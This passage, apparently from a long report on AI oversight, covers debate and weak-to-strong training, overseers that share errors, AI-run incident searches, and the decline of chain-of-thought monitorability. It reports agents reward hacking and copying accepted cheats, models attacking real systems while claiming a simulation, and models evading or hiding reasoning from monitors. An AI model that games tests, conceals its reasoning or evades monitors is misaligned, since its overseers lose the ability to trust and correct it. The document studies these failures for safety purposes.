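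The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct, until the researchers limited the length of its criticisms. They think debate training probably leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. In the MIT experiment, debaters gained nothing from being more capable, but none of them had trained against the judge. Added capability may help the overseen side little before such training and a lot during it.

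If Greenblatt's side is right that misses in training lead to more attempts after release, a method that keeps the judge reliable in training could also leave monitors with fewer attempts to catch later. But the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where there is a right answer, and persuasive nonsense may be much harder to detect in a research plan.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Debate tries to make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. Another line of research tests whether a stronger model can learn the right lesson even from verdicts that contain errors. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a model at about the level of GPT-4 on answers from one at about the level of GPT-2, and the student did substantially better than its teacher. A possible explanation is that the student already knew much of what it needed,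 and the teacher's imperfect answers were enough to show it what the task was.

The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The student's best possible score is what it would reach if trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student's best possible score is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

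Recovery is usually incomplete. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak teachers still lag behind those trained on correct answers, and that a teacher's confident errors can severely hurt the student's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in experiments with language models, too many examples from a weak teacher can eventually wipe out the gain. One theory is that a student trained for long enough starts to copy the teacher's errors.

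Models can also do this kind of research themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had spent seven days on the problem with a pair of small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on it for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. This is an example of capability helping oversight, but the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production version of Claude Sonnet, as gentic.news reported. The agents' research also needed oversight, because Anthropic found that they had sometimes engaged in reward hacking in ways it hadn't anticipated.

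A deeper problem with the weak-teacher experiments is that the students had no reason to resist the lesson. A student that works out what its teacher wants and which answers the teacher can't check could satisfy the teacher without learning to do what the teacher meant. We can't infer from good results with cooperative students how common such cases would be.

### When models make the same mistakes

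Under the Elo formula, an overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between two scores. The formula omits whether the two models tend to get the same things wrong, which can matter as much as how often they are wrong.

Some overlap is inevitable. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1% by chance alone, so they will match on 82%. A standard measure of similarity removes this expected agreement:

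similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how confident each model is. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

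Oversight is weaker when the overseer makes the same errors as the model it checks. In a hypothetical case, a worker model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an overseer objects whenever its own answer differs. The overseer misses exactly the errors it shares with the worker.

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 100 | 50 |
| Errors they share, which the overseer misses | 20 | 30 |
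| Misses expected if errors were unrelated | 10 | 2.5 |
| Similarity | 0.11 | 0.58 |

Both models in the newer pair are wrong half as often as their predecessors, yet more errors get through. Someone who looked only at the overseer's accuracy would expect a large improvement. The real trend may be weaker than in this example. Better models would then let fewer errors through, but the reduction would be smaller than one would expect from their scores.

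Goel and colleagues also found that model judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. A large Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Every judge favoured similar models, even after the researchers allowed for real differences in accuracy. Student models also learned more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from their own.

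This makes a natural remedy, having several overseers vote, less effective. If five judges share a blind spot, all five will miss the same error. Carro and colleagues found that adding more model judges didn't significantly improve a panel's accuracy, although they didn't test whether shared errors were the reason. Chains of overseers may have the same problem, especially if a single company builds every overseer from similar data.

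Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. They found that similarity correlates with the bias but did not show that it causes the bias. The errors they studied were also unintentional, and nobody has established that two models that get the same date wrong would also both miss deliberate sabotage.

Still, the most accurate overseer may not be the best one. Suppose the newer worker in the example has a different overseer, which is wrong on 100 questions instead of 50 but whose errors are unrelated to the worker's. It misses only 5 of the worker's 50 errors, while the more accurate overseer missed 30. It also objects to 95 correct answers instead of 20, so somebody has to sort through many more false alarms.

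## AI systems used as overseers

Researchers stage debates and hidden-flaw games to see what might happen, but AI companies already use their models as overseers. Some of that work would be impossible without the models. The results vary widely in reliability.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour by Claude. It began searching 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on 23 July and had found three incidents by 24 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

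AI agents ran the search and missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and might have remained unnoticed if the company had not invited an outside investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

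Reviewing all 481 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 20,000 working years. Reviewing only the 9.2 million flagged ones would still take nearly 400. Five minutes is also a low estimate, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that misses a fifth of incidents would still find all four 41% of the time, and one that misses half would find them 6% of the time. Claude also never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first pass set aside. That pass looked for internet access, so the search provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, such as quietly skewed research.

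### Proofs that need no trust in the prover

People can rely on a machine-checked proof without relying on the AI that wrote it. Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. This finds many bugs but can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 of the libraries OSS-Fuzz tests. Such work, called formal verification, used to take years of expert effort.

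Claude turned existing crash tests into mathematical statements and proved them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At about 33 lines per instruction, the proofs are too long for anyone to read in full.

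When a language model writes a proof, a separate program called Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker rejects an invalid proof whether the model made a mistake or tried to deceive. It is also small enough for experts to verify.

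Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the crash tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. Someone has to fix a program's bugs before the proof can succeed.

The guarantee covers only the statement that Claude proved. A program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer, or send a user's password to a stranger. The proofs also assume that a real processor and operating system behave like their mathematical models. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes another AI-assisted proof and points out that working on the finished machine code removes the need to trust the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Anthropic's proofs have the same advantage.

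Claude agents also produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that the theorem the agents proved matched the standard statement, because a prover could otherwise succeed by proving something easier. Mathematicians already had the right statement of Fermat's theorem, and it is one line long. For most software, somebody has to write a statement of what the program should do and then judge whether it captures what people want.

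### Translating internal activity into text

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has moved from trying to explain neural networks fully to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a worry that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers will learn less from their outputs and written reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

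One of the team's tools is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two models. One receives the activations of the model under study and writes a description of them. The other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

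But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. If one person described a painting over the telephone and another repainted it, they could do this well with a private code that would mislead anyone else on the line. The tool's descriptions read as ordinary English, though, and they became more informative during training. When auditors used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

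The incidents of 2026 were harder to interpret. While Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic examined 234 actions accompanied by this claim, and for 44 of them (19%) the tool's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. The model may have internally represented its surroundings as real despite what it wrote. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. Mythos 5 also told investigators in 2,430 answers that its actions were harmless. For 4% of these answers, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was rationalising, but Anthropic notes that the tool may only have been describing the argument in the model's written answer.

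Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools of this kind, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. On this evidence, an alert from such a monitor is a good reason to investigate but not enough to settle what a model was doing.

### When checking is easier than producing

People can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust because they can check the proof, but they can't rely on Claude's review of transcripts unless they trust Claude. Capability helps an overseer most when results are easier to check than to produce, the overseer has evidence that the overseen system can't shape, it is trustworthy, its errors are independent, and there is enough money and time to use it on everything.

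An overseer that has no easy way to check work must either redo it or judge it by how it looks. Anthropic tested how the safeguard in Claude Code, which blocks dangerous actions, would have responded to three of its incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's work looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise. Whether the work was an exercise or a crime depended on who owned the computers, which is hard to tell from a transcript.

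Capability can sometimes make checking easier. The claim "This program never crashes" is very hard to check, and Claude made it easy by supplying a proof. Developers could ask capable models for such evidence wherever it exists. But nobody knows how to state formally that a research plan is honest, or that an agent will behave well next month, so proof checkers can't help with those claims.

### Evidence the overseen system can't shape

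An overseer that relies on a model's own account may accept the model's mistakes too. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no one was being harmed.

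People made a similar mistake. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. In the research model's incident, the same monitor would have flagged the behavior only because the model noticed the harm and stated it in its reasoning, since the actions alone didn't trigger it. An overseer therefore does better if it can examine the actions and the reasoning separately and notice when they disagree.

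Activations are promising for oversight because a model doesn't produce them for a reader. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to rely on text that the agents had partly altered. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. As far as those reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity during the incident.

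### A trustworthy overseer

When AI systems act as overseers, people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system, and nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. An untrustworthy overseer may approve what it should stop, and its reports will still look normal. This is less of a problem for proofs, since the checker is a simple program, but it affects the translation tool because both of its parts begin as copies of the model they are meant to expose.

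An overseer that behaves well when a developer tests it on its own may behave differently at work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supports this concern with 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

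Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, or that the teammate's code may simply show them how to pass. There is evidence for both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied.

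Catching cheats was also not enough to prevent more of them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. Of the four factors, the miss rate stayed below 1%, while the attempt rate was about five times that of agents working alone.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. When agents saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

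These agents were workers, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. No agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem.

The reviewer was the same OpenAI model as the workers that cheated readily, yet it did its own job almost perfectly. A model that cheats as a worker can evidently still be a good overseer, at least when it has a clear rule to apply and nothing to gain from bending it. But an overseer that shares a record with the agents it watches is exposed to the same influence that changed the workers' behaviour, and testing the overseer alone would not show how it responds to that influence.

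### Errors of its own

An overseer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it oversees, as the comparison of models with similar mistakes showed. Anthropic's investigation gives more hopeful results for a copy of the same model, which might be expected to be the worst possible overseer for this reason.

During its incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history of the run, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. For the research model, the figures were 31% during the run and 66% afterwards.

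The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but what it had already done seems to have biased it. A fresh copy doesn't have that history, so it makes different errors even though its weights are identical. This advantage disappears if the overseer reads the model's reasoning and adopts its conclusion, as the offline monitor did. A fresh copy also can't catch errors that the model makes in every context. Catching those would require a different model, a different kind of evidence or a person.

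### Money and time for everything

Even the best monitor can't catch problems in work it doesn't review. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts, after the fact. The three incidents found in its first search came from six runs. A random 5% sample of a company's runs would have only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of those six.

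A review can come too late to prevent an escape, even if it covers everything. Anthropic has since built monitors that block an attempted escape before it happens, end the task and alert a person. They reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the recorded incidents, but Anthropic built them in response to those same incidents, so they may do less well on unfamiliar behaviour.

False alarms are also a problem. Anthropic leaves some of its ordinary safeguards out of cybersecurity tests because they raise too many flags. In the large search, if Claude had wrongly escalated 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to read 92,000 of them.

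Growing AI capability can add to the work that needs oversight as well as to the means of overseeing it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning) faster than its automated review could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and problems appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Even then, some flawed environments that the automated monitors had caught stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms.

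## Reading a model's written reasoning

AI companies rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes as it works. Until early 2026, measurements suggested that this text would stay useful to monitors for some time. Later measurements gave much less reason to expect this.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., AISI, May 2026) describes written reasoning as the most informative signal that monitors currently have and one of the most persuasive kinds of evidence for getting decision-makers to act.

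METR measured how much it helps a monitor to read an AI agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It had agents try to complete a side task without being caught by an AI monitor. When the agent was GPT-5, access to its reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by over 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors usually caught it without them. When monitors couldn't read the reasoning, the agent's chance of success seemed to depend on its capability relative to the monitor's, much as in the oversight games.

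### Why hard problems leave a trail

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a problem has too many steps for that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Most people need paper to multiply 4,817 by 3,926, and anyone who finds the paper can see how they did it. Likewise, a model that needs a long plan to do something harmful will probably have to write some of the plan down.

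OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two more reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. Reinforcement learning favours reasoning that helps a model reach a good answer, so the text tends to contain steps that contributed to the answer. Developers also try not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, so training puts little pressure on it to censor the text.

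A model's written reasoning can leave out steps and still be enough for oversight, as long as the monitor can work out what the model is doing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model doing a long multiplication can skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor knows that too.

Two abilities make it less effective to monitor a model's written reasoning. The first is reasoning without writing the steps down, which reduces the model's need to write anything. The second is controlling what its written reasoning contains, which lets the model write at length and still leave out what a monitor would look for.

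### How OpenAI scored monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 study used 13 evaluations of three kinds.

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which one the model used.
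- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the model's reasoning or actions.

OpenAI calls its score g-mean². In its standard form, it multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work, and one that flags at random by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

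Intervention tests need a correction because a model may do what the hint suggests for other reasons. Suppose the hint suggests answer B, and the model gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and 21 of 30 with it. About 6 of those 21 would probably have been B anyway, so only about 15 are due to the hint, and the monitor can't be expected to find signs of the hint in the rest.

Chance can also produce an apparent effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, monitors seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced this to noise. By then the model rarely sandbagged, so the monitor was failing to find sandbagging that mostly hadn't happened. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. This leaves too few valid cases to report results for the late part of the run. Monitors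 can therefore be harder to test on better-behaved models, because there is less misbehaviour to find.

### Small models that think for longer

Most of the results in December 2025 were reassuring. In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor. Stronger monitors did better, and giving a monitor more time to think helped more when it could read the model's reasoning.

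OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early in training, then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Monitorability was very low in one test, in which models adjusted their moral judgements to please the user. OpenAI could recover some missing information by asking a model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The reasoning the model wrote before replying was more informative to monitors than the reply.

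To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared the models using amounts at which they were equally capable.

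The result was that a smaller model reasoning at length was easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one reasoning briefly. A larger model does more computation for each word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The smaller model needs more computation overall to match the larger one. If a developer used that extra computation to let the larger model think for longer, it would be slightly more capable than the smaller model but much harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the small loss of capability from choosing the smaller model the "monitorability tax".

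This is the best direct evidence of a trade-off between size and thinking time, but OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI didn't consider waiting time either, and a user may not want an answer that takes several times as long.

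### Following instructions about reasoning

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on the second ability. Its test has over 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. Controllability is the share of reasoning texts that obey the instruction.

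The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood what they had to do, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, though the effect levelled off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. One small open model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control scores only slightly.

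A simple calculation shows why length matters. If a model breaks the instruction in 1% of its sentences, independently each time, it gets through 50 sentences without a slip 61% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50), but through 500 less than 1% of the time. To get through 500 as reliably as 50, it would have to cut its slip rate by a factor of ten.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point, but it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low as models improved. Obeying an instruction about lower-case letters is also only a rough stand-in for hiding a harmful plan, because a model might find one much easier than the other.

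Two months later, Taylor and colleagues were more pessimistic. They wrote that oversight depends on "contingent properties" of current systems, features that developers happen to have now and could lose, such as reasoning in readable text. They identified more than twenty ways oversight might degrade. Some have nothing to do with how well a model reasons. For example, future systems might store their memories as numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights while in use. None of these is certain, but they judged that oversight would probably get worse unless people intervened, and that newer methods weren't mature enough to compensate.

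### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra came out that September. According to The Stack, its developer's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning compared with earlier models. Even monitors that could see both its reasoning and its actions did significantly worse than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

Controllability had risen sharply. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9% when the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

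The same commentary argues that the comparison understates the change, because Astra needs fewer tokens to do the same work. Under the simple model of slips, a 60.9% success rate over 1,000 tokens implies 0.7% over 10,000. But a model that can do in 1,000 tokens what used to take 10,000 finishes before it reaches the length at which its control would almost always fail. Controllability therefore becomes more of a problem as models do more reasoning without writing it down, even if they get no better at following instructions.

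OpenAI gives reasons not to overinterpret this. Its findings about evasion come largely from tests that instructed Astra to avoid the monitors. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, though AISI's simulations of unsanctioned attacks showed the opposite trend. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. On that basis, it suggests that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

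*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that last step. A harmful task may need a lot of written reasoning without needing any that looks suspicious, just as someone plotting a revolution can safely write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read. OpenAI has some evidence to the contrary. It gave Astra extra mathematics problems to solve secretly, and a monitor with full access detected the extra work every time. But that monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, and a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have such a specific target.

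People also disagree about the cause of the drop. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence and ruled out two other causes: changes to the network's design, and training that directly rewards or penalises the reasoning. According to the commentary, capability explains much of the drop, but the drop is too large for capability alone. Astra uses some "recurrent depth", a design that lets a network do more thinking without writing it down, although OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far. Astra's pretraining data may also have included many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

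Developers could reverse a design change or, with more difficulty, filter the data. If capability is the main cause, the decline will continue as long as models keep improving in the same way.

### OpenAI changes its forecast

OpenAI's November 2026 study links unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, and controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated text. It concludes that monitoring written reasoning will become harder as models become more intelligent.

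The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which reflects how surprised a model is by real text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability the model gave to the word that came next)

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. If a model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

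Models that predict text better also tend to do more reasoning without writing it down, probably because a lot of text gives answers without the working. To predict the last line of a sum from the first, a network has to do the sum itself. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link and asks every leading company to publish how strong it is in its own models, as OpenAI has done. A company can't simply give up better prediction, measured as lower perplexity, because that is the purpose of pretraining.

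The finding about reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier work. In the March experiment, reinforcement learning sharply reduced controllability, but the model was small and its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. Leading models are trained on many kinds of task, some of which may teach them to follow instructions more closely, including instructions about their reasoning. If so, the March result was correct for the model tested but doesn't generalise to leading models.

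OpenAI's December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability may also still hold. The November study measured two abilities that could reduce monitorability, which OpenAI calls imperfect proxies. A model may be able to leave things out of its reasoning but seldom do so. But Astra's scores had also fallen on the direct tests of monitorability.

### Forty minutes in the head

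AISI's second report, published on 2 December 2026, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues say some are weakening faster than they had expected in May.

Researchers tested models' unwritten reasoning by asking them to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. They rated each problem by how long a strong mathematics competition student would take to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, puts Astra's level at about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes.

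Some of this performance might come from memory. When AISI first tested Astra, it put the figure at about 30 minutes and warned that some of the problems might have been in the model's training data. A separate team tested Astra on its own tasks, which go beyond mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

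Even the low end of that range is surprising. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes well ahead of that forecast and may already have passed 30.

Controllability has also increased. Recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out unprompted in real use.

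AISI told models to try to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment, watched by a monitor that could see only their actions. In the runs where models tried, recent ones got past the monitor more often than earlier ones, though one recent model refused in most of its runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

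OpenAI isn't the only company affected. 凤凰网科技 also reports that Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. But when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken internal monitoring, the attempts were still visible in their written reasoning.

### Two ways to become more capable

A model can solve a harder problem by writing more steps, which makes its reasoning easier to monitor, or by doing more work between the written steps, which makes its reasoning harder to monitor. This difference could explain why more thinking made models both more capable and easier to monitor in December 2025, while a year later the most capable models were among the hardest to monitor.

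Suppose a model can do at most *h* minutes' worth of a student's work before it has to write something down. It then faces a problem that takes a student *L* minutes. It needs *L* ÷ *h* stretches of unwritten work, rounded up, with a note between each stretch and the next:

notes needed = (*L* ÷ *h*, rounded up) − 1

The table compares AISI's figure for earlier models with its figure for Astra.

| Length of problem for a student | Notes needed if *h* is 6 minutes | Notes needed if *h* is 40 minutes |
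|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 0 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 79 | 11 |

Longer thinking increases *L*, the length of problem a model can solve, so a monitor has more to read. But better pretraining increases *h*, the amount of work a model can do between written notes, so a monitor has less to read. If a new model doubled both, it would need about as many notes for its hardest work as its predecessor did, but they would be spread over twice as much thinking.

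That balance applies only to the hardest problems a model can solve. A given harmful scheme doesn't take more thought when the model improves. If the scheme takes 30 minutes' thought, the earlier model has to write at least four notes and the later one doesn't have to write any, however long it is able to think. A monitor reading the later model's reasoning can then detect the scheme only if the model writes about it anyway.

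The formula gives the least a model would have to write, and current models usually write far more. A minute of student work is also a poor unit of computation, and mathematics may be unusually easy or hard to do without writing. The table therefore describes how much evidence a model has to leave, rather than predicting what monitors will see. That evidence should remain available even if the model is working against its overseers.

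Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the miss rate in the four-factor formula, depending on how the developer produced that capability. Developers have some control over this, because they can use a smaller model that reasons for longer, although this takes more computation and time. A company may be reluctant to do this alone, since its product would be slower or more expensive than its competitors'. Better pretraining also produces better monitors, but a monitor can't read reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

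### Training models to show their reasoning

If models no longer have to write out their reasoning, developers might train them to do it anyway. Asking alone may not be enough. Monitors caught less of the model Astra's cheating when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. But telling it to be more monitorable seemed to bring no improvement over its normal behaviour.

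Rewarding reasoning that a monitor approves of is the obvious method, but it is risky. If training penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop writing this and keep cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid this kind of training but found in 2026 that it had sometimes graded models' reasoning by accident. It investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to have been substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds that the evidence from OpenAI's investigation removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

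Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October, propose a method that uses no monitor during training. They reward a model when its reasoning carries information about what it goes on to do. The model answers the same question several times, with fresh reasoning each time, and each answer earns a reward based on

log (probability of the answer after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that answer after all the reasonings)

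Suppose there are four attempts, and the answer from one of them has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or 0.83. If the reasoning had no bearing on the answer, the probability would be the same in all four cases and the reward would be log 1, which is 0.

A model could cheat this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings, which would carry information that no monitor could read. To discourage this, the method also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning.

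Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. Another, which played a customer service agent, had been trained on documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that would get it shut down. None of those documents showed the model how to disguise its reasoning, but it learned to do so. This somewhat supports the worry that Astra picked up something similar from descriptions of monitoring in its pretraining data.

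| Model | Misbehaviour | Share the monitor caught | Unnoticed, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before retraining | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85 |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17 |
| Customer service, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34 |
| Customer service, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2 |

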